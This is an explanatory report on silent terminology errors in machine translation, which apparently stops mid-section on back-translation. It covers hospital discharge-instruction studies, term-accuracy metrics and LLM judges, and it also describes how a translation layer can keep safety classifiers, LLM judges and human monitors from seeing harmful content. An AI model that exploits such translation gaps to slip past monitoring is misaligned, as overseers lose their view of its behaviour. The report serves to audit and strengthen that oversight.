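# Undetected terminology errors when safety-relevant text is machine-translated

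## Where translation enters safety work and why a wrong term goes unnoticed

People who test AI systems, monitor them or write rules for them depend on machine translation, because much of their material is in English while the systems serve users in many languages. A translation can read well and still contain a mistranslated word that leads the reader to do the wrong thing. Someone who reads only one of the two languages will see no sign of the error.

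Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the Virginia Department of Health's page of frequently asked questions stated in English that "the vaccine is not required." The Spanish version read "la vacuna no es necesaria," which means "the vaccine is not necessary." WRIC's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website*, a January 2021 report from a Richmond television station, traced the sentence to Google Translate, which the department used to offer its site in more than 90 languages. KFF Health News' *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine 'Not Necessary'* gave the same account. Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community* reported that the wording stayed online for nearly a month.

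The department's communications director defended the translation, telling WRIC that "many Spanish speakers do read this form as it was intended," meaning that nobody would force the vaccine on them. The defense is partly fair, since *necesario* can mean "required" in the right context. But the English sentence was about a legal duty, and Spanish has an unambiguous word for that, *obligatoria*. The corrected page uses it and adds a recommendation to get vaccinated. Until then, an official checking the English would have seen no error, nor would a resident reading the Spanish, which was a correct, ordinary sentence. A member of a state vaccination advisory group raised the objection, and few of the other 90 languages are likely to have had such a reader.

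The department used Google Translate as a translation layer, an automatic translation step between the author of a text and the person or model that acts on it.

### How automatic translation produces a text

A neural translation system is a network that learns from documents paired with their translations. It writes a translation one small piece at a time, generally choosing a piece that is probable given the source and what it has already written. This procedure does not check words against an approved list, and it does not stop when the system meets a word that was rare or absent in its training data. In 2020 Facebook's system turned the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, into an obscenity when it translated Burmese posts into English. Al Sharou (2025), in *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation*, reports Facebook's explanation that the name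 was missing from the Burmese-English training data. That mistake was obvious, but if the system had supplied another politician's name, an English reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also write one piece at a time. They learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages, little of it paired with translations, and they translate when prompted. A dedicated system typically takes only a text and a pair of languages, while a language model also accepts instructions about the audience, the tone and which words to use for which terms. This flexibility also lets the content drift from the source. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 restate passages from an English edition of Marcus Aurelius to make them easy to read. Only 14 percent of the content words found in either version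 appeared in both. After a researcher put lost content back, the figure was 45 percent. A language model may also answer a text, or decline to handle it, instead of translating it.

Large language models and dedicated translation systems can both mistranslate specialist terms. *ITALERT* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Google's translation system on emergency texts from Italy's civil protection department and found that both had trouble with the field's terminology.

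### Four positions of a translation layer

An operator whose model works best in English may translate incoming messages before the model processes them. A safety classifier, a model that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, often runs on the same English text. Suppose a Spanish-speaking parent writes that their child has an *intoxicación*, which means poisoning, and the translation system writes "intoxication." The model and the classifier both receive a fluent English sentence about drunkenness, without the original Spanish word. The parent never sees the translation and knows only that the answer is odd.

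**Model output on its way to a monitor.** A monitor is a person or system that reads another system's inputs or outputs to catch harm. It may be a human reviewer, a safety classifier or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. When the answer is in Lao and the monitor works in English, the monitor cannot tell whether an alarming word came from the model or from the translation. Police in Israel faced a similar problem in 2017, when a Palestinian construction worker posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook and the site translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Officers detained him for several hours, and Al Sharou recounts that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before they acted. That error came to light because it caused an arrest. A threat mistranslated as a greeting would raise no alarm, so public cases probably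 overrepresent false alarms.

Teams often write safety test prompts in English and translate them to find out how a model behaves in other languages. If the scores differ between languages, the team cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model behaved differently or the translation changed what the prompt asked for.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) machine-translated 100 short crisis scenarios into more than thirty languages and asked Llama 3.2, a general language model, to rate the urgency of each one. It rated one scenario "not urgent" in Chinese, "high" in English and "critical" in Latin American Spanish. The researchers attribute such differences largely to translation quality, but Llama 3.2 is also weak in many of these languages, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Their small study with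 bilingual speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi provides stronger evidence. Participants mostly agreed on urgency across languages, but a few scenarios fell from "critical" in English to "not urgent" in translation. The researchers suspect that a single keyword, perhaps a word like "immediately," explains such cases, but they have not shown this.

**Policies and instructions.** This position covers content rules for human reviewers, public warnings, and the system prompts (standing instructions from an operator) and tool descriptions that guide a model. The reader has to follow the translated rule without seeing the authoritative wording, and the author cannot see how the rule has changed in translation. Virginia's page is one example. A larger one is the US National Weather Service's program, which uses AI to translate forecasts and warnings into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese,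 French and Samoan. About a quarter of the service's forecast offices were taking part in December 2025, according to GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. The auditors criticized the service for not having documented measurable performance goals for the project.

### What makes a term error silent

A term is a word or phrase with a fixed meaning in a field or document, such as a hazard name, a legal category or the name of a tool. A silent term error is a wrong translation of a term in otherwise fluent text, which a reader who knows only the target language cannot notice. A grammar error, by contrast, is visible to any competent reader of that language. An omission of source content can also be invisible to someone who reads only the translation, but the remaining text is still correct, and comparing lengths or numbered items with the source sometimes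 exposes the gap. An acceptable synonym changes the word without changing what the reader understands.

Bilingual readers make roughly these distinctions when they judge consequences. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked five bilingual annotators which Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, many of them deliberately damaged, were safe to pass on. From the sentences with the strongest agreement, they chose ten safe ones and ten that needed review for a later experiment. The safe sentences included some with a swapped synonym, altered word order or a misspelling. Most of those that needed review had altered or missing content.

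Whether a word counts as a synonym depends on the document, however. In February 2025, automatic subtitles from the Japanese broadcaster NHK rendered "Senkaku Islands" as "Diaoyu Islands." These are the Japanese and Chinese names for the same islands, which both countries claim. The subtitle referred to the right place but used the wrong term for a Japanese public broadcaster. NHK considered the error serious enough to end the subtitle service, which it had run since 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 934*. Organizations settle such questions in a glossary, a list of source terms with their approved translations, which they give to a translation system or use to check its output.

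A wrong term can also be easy to notice. In a study of museum visitors, the translation of one test sentence rendered *instrumento de cuerda*, a string instrument, as "bristle instrument," which an attentive English reader will recognize as odd. Another rendered *pisé letras*, "I stepped on letters," as "write letters," which is plausible English but sends the reader to the wrong place. This second kind of error goes unnoticed by readers who cannot check the Spanish.

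### How far readers trust fluent mistranslations

That museum study is the most direct evidence on this point. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, rated the translations, and chose which of two pictures matched the place described. The second and third translations contained errors. Visitors with strong Spanish detected errors of every type. Those with some Spanish rated clumsy wording lower but missed the changes of meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish noticed neither, even though native English speakers had been able to spot the clumsy wording from the English alone while the researchers were preparing the material.

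Misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but did not lower their confidence in the choice. The researchers conclude that such readers rely on a translation more because they have no method for judging it than because they are convinced by it. After each choice the visitors learned whether they had been right, and those who had been misled by a translation were more likely to try comparing the two texts, without success. A monitor reading translated transcripts seldom gets that feedback. A professional reviewer might take more care, since the stakes in the museum were trivial, but would still not know the source language.

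An earlier pilot suggests the same. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five translated news passages and varied the fourth. A clumsy passage cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. A fluent passage with the wrong meaning lowered it by only 0.21, a change the researchers could not distinguish from the control group's. Trust in the misleading passage did not drop even after participants saw a human translation beside it. The study used only one misleading passage and never checked whether participants had noticed the contradiction, so the result is suggestive at most.

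Clumsy wording has since become a rarer warning sign. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers correctly labeled a literary excerpt as human or machine work in 34 of 60 cases, no better than chance. When they compared two versions, they thought the one they preferred was the human one in 28 of 30 comparisons. They were relying on the quality of the prose to judge its origin, which worked poorly.

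A text's author knows exactly what it should convey but is hardly better placed to spot a bad translation. In their main experiment, Ki and colleagues asked English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of English health guidance were good enough to share with a neighbor. Without help, participants judged 73 percent of the good translations correctly but only 51 percent of the bad ones, about the same as guessing.

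A study by Mao and colleagues suggests that reviewers may not notice lost meaning even when they can compare a translation with its source. Its 306 participants could read both texts because the supposed translations were English paraphrases, presented as text that had been translated into Chinese and back. For simple stories, people rated the version that kept more of the source 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For dense passages of Marcus Aurelius, the difference was only 0.02, although the easy version had lost far more. The researchers tested the two versions in separate periods, used only two texts at each level, and did not test content policies. Still, a policy full of conditions and exceptions resembles the dense passages more than the simple stories, so a reviewer who gives its translation a single overall rating may miss the same kind of loss.

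People who cannot read a translation have two common ways to assess it. Back-translation means translating it back into the original language and comparing the result with the original. This is intuitive and almost free, but Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* that it mixes errors from both passes, and that the return pass can hide a mistake by repairing it. For example, *no es necesaria* could easily come back as "is not required." Quality estimation scores a translation automatically, without a human reference translation. The models generally learn to predict how people rate a translation as a whole, so a sentence that is good except for one wrong term may still score well.

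## How often translation systems get terms wrong, and why

Much of the evidence on how often machine translation gets safety instructions wrong comes from hospitals. When an emergency department sends a patient home, a doctor writes a note about the diagnosis, the medicines to take and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional translation of such material commonly takes several days, so clinicians often use Google Translate. Like safety rules in other settings, the notes are short and full of terms, and readers act on them.

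### Errors in discharge instructions

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 emergency department notes through Google Translate. Bilingual translators turned the 647 sentences in each language back into English, and clinicians compared them with the originals. The clinicians judged 92 percent of the Spanish sentences and 81 percent of the Chinese sentences accurate. Errors with the potential for significant harm affected 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese. Notes averaged six or seven sentences, so the Chinese rate comes to about one sentence with such an error for every two notes.

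The true error rates may have been higher. A second translator rechecked only the back-translations that the clinicians had marked as inaccurate. If the first translator had unknowingly corrected an error while translating back into English, nobody would have caught it.

Of the 251 sentences containing medical terms, 12 percent were potentially harmful when translated into Chinese, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the sentences, the odds of harm were still 2.4 times as high when a medical term was present. They found no such link in Spanish, but with only 15 harmful Spanish sentences, they could easily have missed one.

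Those figures are out of date. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, later compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese, but did worse in Russian. The potential for clinical harm was 6 percent or less. Khoong's earlier poster on 50 notes, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, apparently from the same project, reported 94.6 percent accuracy in Chinese for GPT and 89.5 percent for Google Translate. If the notes were about as difficult as those in the 2019 study, Google's error rate in Chinese had fallen by almost half.

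Translation systems now handle Spanish comparatively well. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 notes. Two physicians and two medical interpreters rated the translations, which averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 on every measure.

Martos and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure translator, a dedicated translation system, on 34 sets of instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle, split into 148 passages of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored each passage without knowing whether a machine or a human translator had produced it. The table gives the share of texts with at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

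| Language | Passages, machine | Passages, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The last two columns matter to anyone who translates long documents. The Spanish error rate was 7 percent per passage but 24 percent per set of instructions, even though the sets averaged only four or five passages.

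A conference abstract, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), reports a much better result for Chinese. Medical interpreters scored 477 translations of 53 notes into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, again without knowing who or what had produced them. In Chinese, both ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate came within half a point of the professionals on every five-point scale. Clinically significant errors were not significantly more frequent in the machine translations, and the interpreters often mistook machine translations for professional ones. The stricter margin of 0.2 points that Martos and colleagues applied does not explain the disagreement, because the Azure translator's Chinese scores in their study were between 0.5 and 0.95 points below the professionals'. The two studies used different translation systems,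 texts and raters, any of which could explain it.

Results for other languages vary as much. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with professional translators on 20 pediatric notes in six languages. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations. ChatGPT-4o matched the professionals in Spanish and Bengali, generally scored lower in Chinese and Arabic, and did worst in Somali and Armenian. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional ones.

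In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) translated only four notes into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese with ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. The hospital's medical translators found five potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate and none from ChatGPT-4. The result for ChatGPT-4 is weak evidence of safety because it produced only twelve short texts. If one text in five contained a harmful error, a sample of twelve would still contain none about 7 percent of the time.

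### Reading these rates with care

All of these studies count errors of every kind. The harmful errors that Martos and colleagues describe include an omitted instruction to take rescue medication and a wrong word for a feeding tube. Only the second is a terminology error, but both count toward the same percentage.

Raters also disagree. In the Claude Sonnet study, one reviewer marked a translation as substandard because it rendered "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*. On review, the team accepted the phrase as one of several Spanish terms for the injury and attributed the objection to regional vocabulary. Brewster and colleagues found only moderate agreement between raters in five of their six languages.

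In the Seattle study, each translator scored about half of the passages in a language, so one strict scorer could raise that language's error rates considerably. This may be one reason the professional translations had important errors in 20 percent of Chinese passages but only 7 percent of Spanish ones. Comparing machine and professional translations within one language is therefore more informative than comparing languages.

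The language models tested in the discharge studies are older than the publication dates suggest, all dating from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, at least in widely used languages, but a pipeline may not use one. The Seattle hospital chose a dedicated translation system over a language model, partly because its informatics leaders feared that a language model would add made-up content. An operator needs to know which system the pipeline uses before applying a published error rate to it.

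All the discharge studies also tested translation out of English. Monitors more often read translations into English, so these rates do not apply directly to what they read.

### Errors in terms alone

Studies of scientific translation count term errors separately. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation on English abstracts about language technology. They annotated every error in 24 French translations of abstracts that averaged 150 words. DeepL made 4.5 term errors per abstract, Systran 6 and eTranslation 8.1. Many were slight. In the one scorecard they print as an example, seven of the eight term errors are minor.

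Term errors made up 46 percent of all errors for DeepL, 43 percent for Systran and 36 percent for eTranslation, although DeepL made the fewest term errors. It made 44 percent fewer term errors than eTranslation, but almost two-thirds fewer errors of other kinds. If better systems generally follow this pattern, their output will read more smoothly, but term errors will make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Twenty-four translations divided among three systems are too few to establish whether the pattern is general.

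Two groups then corrected the French texts. Researchers in the field, whom the team encouraged to edit their own abstracts, left 1.6 term errors per text, while translators, linguists and translation students left 2.6. The researchers left 68 machine errors of all kinds uncorrected, and the second group left 131. A reviewer who knows both languages may still miss a wrong term because they don't know the field.

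*TermJudge* (2026), which introduces an automatic method for judging translated terms, reports how often a system tuned for geoscience made errors with terms when translating ten research articles from English into French. Human annotators labeled 3,377 occurrences of terms. About 70 percent had no error, and 11 percent had the wrong French equivalent. Most of the others had a different fault, such as bad grammar around the term.

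The same work tested four open language models on texts about language technology. Without a glossary, the models chose a wrong equivalent for 11.7 percent of term occurrences in research papers and 18.6 percent in transcribed talks. Both figures are approximate because an LLM judge produced them. In a comparison with the geoscience annotators, that judge accepted 40 of 65 invented terms as genuine.

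### Why systems choose the wrong word

Translation systems favor probable words, and the everyday meaning of a word is usually more common in their training text than the specialist one. A doctor in the 2019 study wrote "Hold the kidney medicine," meaning that the patient should stop taking it until speaking to the kidney doctor. Google Translate's Spanish version meant "keep the medication," and its Chinese version meant "keep taking" it. The clinicians rated both errors life-threatening. In a more technical example from *TermJudge*, a language model translated "retrieval," the task of finding relevant documents, as *récupération*, a general French word for getting something back, instead of the field's term, *recherche*.

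A word can also have several specialist meanings. The business software company SAP has a dictionary with 27 German translations of "transfer," including *Übertragung* for data, *Übergabe* for goods and *Weiterleitung* for a phone call. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on such ambiguous terms. The model used one of the dictionary's translations 86.9 percent of the time, but the right one only 43.5 percent of the time. A random choice from the dictionary would have been right 24.9 percent of the time.

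The researchers then listed all the permitted translations in the prompt and asked GPT-4.1 to choose the best. It used dictionary words more often (98.2 percent) but chose the right one less often (37.1 percent). Training a smaller model on more than 120,000 human corrections worked better, but among the versions with a statistically significant gain over the trained baseline, the best reached only 56.3 percent.

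The researchers built the test from terms that an earlier machine translation had got wrong and a human editor had corrected, so these error rates don't represent normal ones. Editors also differ in their preferences, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been acceptable. Still, when GPT-4.1 translated without the dictionary, about three-quarters of its wrong answers were valid translations of the term in some other context, and a simple check against the dictionary would have passed them.

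Sometimes a term's meaning depends on information outside the sentence. In the Seattle study, an instruction to check the position of a feeding tube before each meal became an instruction to check the "test tube." Martos and colleagues put "nasogastric" in brackets when they quote the English, which suggests that the original sentence had only "tube." A parent reading the whole page would know which tube it meant, but a system that translates one sentence at a time lacks that context. Authors often create this problem by introducing a term in full and then shortening it. For example, "machine translation" becomes "translation" after the first paragraph, an ordinary word with other meanings.

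More context does not always prevent these errors. Wu and colleagues gave the translation tools complete notes, including one about vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. Google Translate still chose the wrong sense of "date" in Portuguese, and an Albanian translation turned "dates" into "appointments."

Translation systems have few examples of rare terms and abbreviations to learn from. Facebook gave this explanation for its obscene translation of Xi Jinping's name. In the 2019 discharge study, "ED," for emergency department, became "education department" when the Chinese translation was translated back into English. Wu and colleagues' translators objected that Google Translate left "PCP," short for primary care physician, in English, and that the other two tools used Portuguese versions that would not be widely understood in Brazil. A correct translation can also be unclear to patients, as when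 Google Translate replaced an English acronym for a medical condition with the Portuguese one, which patients do not recognize.

When a system has no established translation for a compound term, it may build one from the parts. One language model translated "word embedding," a way of representing words as numbers, as *incorporation de mots*, but French specialists call it *plongement lexical*. Of the 371 geoscience terms with a wrong equivalent, 65 had one invented in this way. A reader outside the field would have no reason to suspect these translations.

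The rarity of a term is a plausible explanation for errors, but it is untested because none of these studies measured how often terms appeared in a system's training data. In the 2019 study, abbreviations in general were not clearly linked to errors. In Chinese, 22 percent of sentences with an abbreviation were inaccurate, compared with 19 percent of all sentences.

The evidence is stronger for errors in the source text. A doctor who meant "low back strain" typed "low back stain," and Google Translate translated "stain" literally, as a patch or spot on the back. An English reader would have corrected the slip without thinking. Khoong and colleagues found that spelling and grammar mistakes were the only feature linked to inaccurate translation in both languages after adjusting for the others. These mistakes raised the odds of an inaccurate translation about 2.6 times. Colloquial phrases also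 caused errors. For example, "If you pass out" became "if it happens outside" in Spanish. Messages typed to a chatbot probably contain at least as many of these mistakes and phrases as a doctor's notes.

Error rates depend most on the target language. Most of the worst results were in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers to judge 20 common discharge phrases. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy in that study was 94 percent for Spanish and 55 percent for Armenian. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, Brewster and colleagues found that the rate of potentially significant errors in Haitian Creole was 33.3 percent for ChatGPT, 23.3 percent for Google Translate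 and 8.3 percent for professionals.

The amount of training text does not fully explain the error rates. ChatGPT-4o did well in Bengali, which researchers have traditionally considered underrepresented, while the Azure translator did badly in Chinese. Differences in grammar between English and the target language may also matter. A team therefore cannot infer a language's error rate from its number of speakers or from results in a neighboring language.

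The languages that are translated worst do not necessarily have the most undetected errors. The Azure translator's Somali scored 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, so a Somali reader would often have noticed that something was wrong. Its Spanish scored 3.82 and had fewer wrong terms, but a wrong term is harder to notice in more fluent text.

### Why the same error keeps coming back

Random errors vary each time, so their effect on an average shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic errors push the result in the same direction every time, so a larger sample only makes the wrong result look more certain.

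Suppose an operator translates 1,000 Spanish messages about poisoning for an English-speaking monitor. If the system mistranslates *intoxicación* as "intoxication" in a random tenth of them, the monitor misses about 100 cases but still sees that users are asking about poison. If the system makes the same mistake every time, all 1,000 messages appear to be about drunkenness, and translating another 10,000 would not correct that impression.

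Term errors tend to be systematic in this way. A translation system applies the same learned preferences to every text, so it usually translates a word similarly in similar sentences. Berger and colleagues' experiment shows how persistent these preferences can be. Their test material came from several translation systems over several years. A newer model, trained on human corrections of such output, repeated the earlier translation's exact mistake 34.4 percent of the time. It used the right term 53.7 percent of the time, so roughly three-quarters of its failures were repeated mistakes.

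Different systems can make the same error. In Albanian, ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate all mistranslated the word "reassuring" and the diagnosis in a note about chest pain. Agreement between two systems is therefore weak evidence that a term is right.

A system doesn't always repeat an error. It may translate a term correctly in one sentence and wrongly in another because the surrounding words differ, and a language model can translate the same text differently on different runs. But machines usually vary their terms less than human translators do, so a bilingual reader who finds one machine error has good reason to search for it in the rest of the text. Correcting that one term throughout may fix hundreds of sentences.

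The number of distinct terms is a better starting point for estimating risk than the number of sentences, since one mistranslated term can affect every sentence that contains it. If a content policy has 20 distinct terms and each has an 11 percent chance of being mistranslated, as in the geoscience articles, the team should expect about two wrong terms, and the chance of having none is only about one in ten. If one of the wrong terms is the name of a prohibited category and occurs 15 times, the translated policy may misstate that category in all 15 places. The 11 percent figure comes from one field and one language pair, and it counts occurrences rather than distinct terms, so it is only a placeholder until the team has measured its own system.

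## Measuring term errors in a translation layer

A team has to compare source and translation term by term to find the error rate of its translation layer. The cheapest way is a software search of the output for approved words. General quality scores, LLM judges and back-translation cost more, and a bilingual specialist's time costs the most. Each of the cheaper checks misses certain errors, so a clean result from one of them may be weak evidence that the terms are correct.

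### Counting approved words

Term accuracy is the share of a term's occurrences whose approved translation appears in the output:

term accuracy = occurrences with an approved translation ÷ all occurrences in the source

If a sentence contains the term twice and its translation contains the approved word once, that makes one success out of two. Term consistency compares the translations only with each other, so it needs no glossary:

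term consistency = occurrences with the most frequent translation ÷ all occurrences in the source

Suppose a batch of Spanish messages contains *intoxicación* (poisoning) 20 times, and the translation layer writes "intoxication" 18 times and "poisoning" twice. Term consistency is 18/20, or 90 percent, and term accuracy is 2/20, or 10 percent. A team that accepts anything above 85 percent consistency would pass this layer. Consistency would also be 90 percent if the layer had written "poisoning" 18 times and "intoxication" twice. In the first case, if an editor changed the two correct translations to match the rest, consistency would rise to 100 percent and accuracy would fall to zero.

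A consistency check is still useful because it lists the different translations of each term. In this example, a bilingual reader could look at two words instead of 20 messages.

Both counts go wrong when words change form. Virginia's corrected vaccine page needed *obligatoria*, which a search for the dictionary form *obligatorio* would miss. One remedy is to lemmatize, or reduce every word to its dictionary form, before comparing. Another is fuzzy matching, which accepts words with nearly the same spelling. Berger and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95. If similarity means the share of matching letters, *obligatorio* and *obligatoria* reach only 0.91. A threshold of 0.85 would accept them, but it would also accept "prescribe" for "proscribe."

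Many terms have several approved translations, and the usual rule counts an occurrence as correct if any of them appears. This is too lenient when the right choice depends on meaning, since any of SAP's 27 German words for "transfer" would pass in any sentence. To prevent this, the glossary needs a separate entry for each meaning, and someone has to decide which meaning each source sentence uses. The rule is also too strict when the glossary is incomplete, because it counts a correct but unlisted synonym or abbreviation as an error.

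The software also has to find every occurrence of a glossary term in the source, even when authors shorten or vary the term. On two collections of language-technology texts, searching only for dictionary forms would have missed about 15 percent of the occurrences found by the detector used in *TermJudge*. In a manual check, about 92 percent of the detector's matches were correct. Half of the incorrect matches came from a single glossary entry, "base," which the detector matched inside words like "rule-based."

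### When the approved word is there and the term is still wrong

A word search counts an approved term as correct even if it is in the wrong place or the sentence has lost its "not." Salmenkivi-Friberg, Hauhio and Nieminen (2026), in *Evaluating Terminology Translation Methods*, tested how well term accuracy matches human judgment. They translated 100 English sentences into Finnish, a heavily inflected language, with five setups. Most of the sentences and terms came from two Finnish government termbanks. Three evaluators judged all 500 translations, including whether the terms were used correctly.

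The researchers used Kendall's tau-b to measure agreement, which is 1 when two measures rank the translations identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Term accuracy scored 0.195. COMET, a general quality score that does not use the glossary, scored 0.322, and an LLM judge scored 0.514.

Two of the five setups force the approved word into the output, so they scored 100 percent regardless of where the word appeared. The termbanks caused other mismatches because their entries are often long and explanatory, such as "presenting official of the Government," and a translation that sensibly used a shorter form counted as an error.

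Term accuracy may be more reliable for an ordinary translation layer with a carefully chosen glossary, since forced words and noisy termbanks are hard cases for it. The evaluators also disagreed about whether terms were correct, with agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Even so, a high term accuracy does not show that the terms are right. The list of failures is more useful because a reviewer can quickly sort it into real errors and gaps in the glossary.

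### Why general quality scores miss single terms

How little one wrong word weighs in a general quality score is clear from a formula in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ number of words

One critical error in a 50-word warning cuts the score to 50. In a 500-word policy, the same error leaves the score at 95, the same as 25 minor errors would. The researchers therefore added a second rule that fails any passage with a critical error, whatever its score. They consider this rule appropriate for readers who cannot check the source. An auditor can apply a similar rule by making a short list of terms that must never be wrong and failing any passage that mistranslates one.

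Most automatic scores come from a model that gives a single rating without counting errors. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 systems on 10,000 Chinese-English sentence pairs from 12 fields, in both directions. In law, an LLM judge gave the translations an average of 92 out of 100, but only 59 percent of the listed terms appeared in the expected form. In science and technology, the quality score was lower (88) but term accuracy was higher (66 percent). These figures understate term accuracy because valid synonyms counted as misses, but they still show that a higher quality score does not have to mean more accurate terms.

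Scores also differ in how reliably they detect wrong words. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) compared the scores of translations before and after adding errors to them. COMET did not penalize wrong word choices, and neither did chrF and BLEU, which measure overlap with a human translation. Two other trained scores, xCOMET and MetricX-24, detected them reliably, as did GEMBA, which prompts a language model for a grade.

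Errors that gave a classical word its modern meaning were harder to detect. They resemble the common term error in which a specialist word gets its everyday meaning. Only the version of MetricX-24 that compares the output with a human translation caught these errors reliably. A live translation layer has no human translation to compare with, so it must rely on quality estimation, which gave only a weak signal of them.

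Automatic metrics can even give literal mistranslations high scores. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), 29 percent of a validation set of social media translations were poor translations that xCOMET rated as high quality. Severe errors also got higher scores than milder ones. The researchers attribute this to word-for-word translation, which stays close to the source. Their study concerns cultural meaning rather than terminology, but a term invented by translating each part of the original is literal in the same way.

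Quality estimation may also miss improvements in terminology. *TermJudge* reports that giving four language models a glossary halved the number of wrong term translations in transcribed talks. But CometKiwi, a quality estimation model, scored the output without a glossary higher in 11 of 16 pairings.

### LLM judges that examine each term

An LLM judge can read each term in context, at the cost of many more model calls. *TermJudge* works in five steps:

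1. The program sets an expected translation for each form of a term. It uses the glossary's translation if there is one, and otherwise the one that the translation system used most often in the document.
2. It accepts every occurrence that matches, without consulting the judge.
3. For the others, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, decides whether the translation is an error and which of 13 kinds it is.
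4. If the model finds no error, it decides whether the document justifies the change of wording. A writer may, for example, spell out a term at first mention.
5. The program averages the penalties over all occurrences.

The first step is risky in the poisoning example. If the glossary had no entry for *intoxicación*, the program would choose "intoxication" as the expected translation because it is the most frequent. The judge would then check that choice, and the program would replace it if the judge rejected it. But if the judge accepted it, the program would miss the 18 errors and send only the two correct translations for review.

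Seven of the 13 kinds of error are wrong equivalents. The table shows how often human annotators found each one in the geoscience articles. Two of the examples come from language technology.

| Wrong equivalent | Example from English to French | Occurrences | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real term for something else | "tremor" as *tremblement de terre*, "earthquake" | 111 | 1 |
| A compound with one wrong part | "fault patches" as *taches de faille*, "fault stains" | 95 | 4 |
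| An invented term | "word embedding" as *incorporation de mots* | 65 | 3 |
| A term left in English | "megathrusts" | 34 | 4 |
| A translated name or abbreviation that should stay as it is | "MORB," a type of rock, as *BDRM* | 23 | 4 |
| A general word | "retrieval" as *récupération* | 23 | 3 |
| A paraphrase | "lithospheric mantle" as "deep layer under the Earth's crust" | 20 | 1 |

These penalties suit scientific translation better than a safety audit. They are highest for terms left in English, which any reader can see, and lowest for the most frequent error, a real term for something else, which is probably the hardest for a reader to notice. An auditor who borrows this list of errors should set new penalties based on what each error might lead a reader to do wrong.

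The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the human labels on 3,373 occurrences. The judge flagged 61 percent of the errors, and 63 percent of its flags were right. Many of the errors it missed were in the grammar around the term rather than the choice of word. Its verdicts were right 66 percent of the time on terms that occurred only once in a document, compared with 79 percent on the rest. It also often put errors in the wrong category. All the human labels came from two annotators working together on the output of one system.

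*TermJudge* is better at comparing systems than at judging individual terms. On biomedical texts, its comparisons of ten sets of translations agreed with human scores at a rate of 0.84, compared with about 0.73 for general quality estimation and 0.59 for chance.

The LLM judge in the Finnish study agreed with the evaluators about correct terms less than they agreed with each other, and it hardly agreed with them about missing terms. But it never accepted the terms in a translation when all three evaluators had rejected them. An LLM judge can help a team decide what a bilingual reviewer should read first, but it misses too many errors to replace that reviewer.

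### Back-translation and direct comparison

Back-translation lets someone who reads only the source language take part in the audit. It exposes a wrong term when that term is translated back accurately, but the same mistake in reverse can restore the original term and hide the error.

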